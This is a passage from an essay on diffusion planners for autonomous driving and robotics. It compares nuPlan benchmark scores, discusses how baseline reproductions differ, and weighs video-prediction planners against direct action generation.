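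Their planner did less well when traffic reacted, scoring 65.2 on the hard scenarios, compared with 68.6 for Diffusion Planner. It had a fifth as much training data, which may explain the difference, or a fixed view of the distant future may make the car less likely to adapt. Li and colleagues argue that tests with recorded traffic better measure a planner's intrinsic quality. That is hard to accept for driving, because other vehicles do respond, even if nuPlan's rule for their behaviour is crude.

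Comparisons between these planners also depend on who ran the baseline. On ordinary scenarios with reacting traffic, Zheng and colleagues reported a score of 82.8 for Diffusion Planner. Pei and colleagues got 82.4 when they reproduced it, but Zhang and colleagues got 77.5. Their own planner scored 80.0, which is higher than their result for the baseline but lower than the score originally reported.

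### Robots, short action sequences and generated video

A car has a controller that can follow almost any reasonable path, but a robot hand rarely has an equivalent, because a planned position for a cup doesn't determine how hard to grip it. This is one reason to generate actions directly, as the diffusion policy of Chi and colleagues does. Its short action sequences suit tasks such as pushing a block, where each contact can change what the robot should do next and there is no long route to find.

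Video planners such as *Compositional Visual Planning* generate pictures and then use an inverse dynamics model to infer the actions. The video model can learn from recordings that don't include robot actions, and only the inverse dynamics model needs action data. But generating pictures takes a lot of computation, and the pictures can leave out critical details. If each pixel covers three millimetres, a picture can't reliably show whether a plug is two millimetres off its socket, and a loose grip may look the same as a firm one.

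Other models generate the video and the actions together. Each denoising step updates both, so each can adjust to the other. Driving research has moved in this direction too, and Yun and colleagues mention DriveLaW, which combines planning with video generation. The video and actions can still disagree, as the states and actions that Diffuser generated together did.

Robot results are mixed on whether predicting the future improves the actions. Doing so made the actions of Chi and colleagues' policy less accurate, but the planner Diffusion Veteran beat two diffusion policies in the simulated Kitchen tasks. The Kitchen systems also differed in their critics and networks, so planning alone may not explain that result. Neither result settles whether predicting video would help.

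A cleaner experiment would train the same network on the same recordings with and without video prediction, to measure what it learns from predicting. It would then change or remove the predicted frames while the robot acts, to measure whether the network uses them. In the chess video model, training on future moves clearly helped, but changing the generated reply almost never changed the first move. If robots behave the same way, they could learn from video prediction and skip the slow step of generating video when they act.
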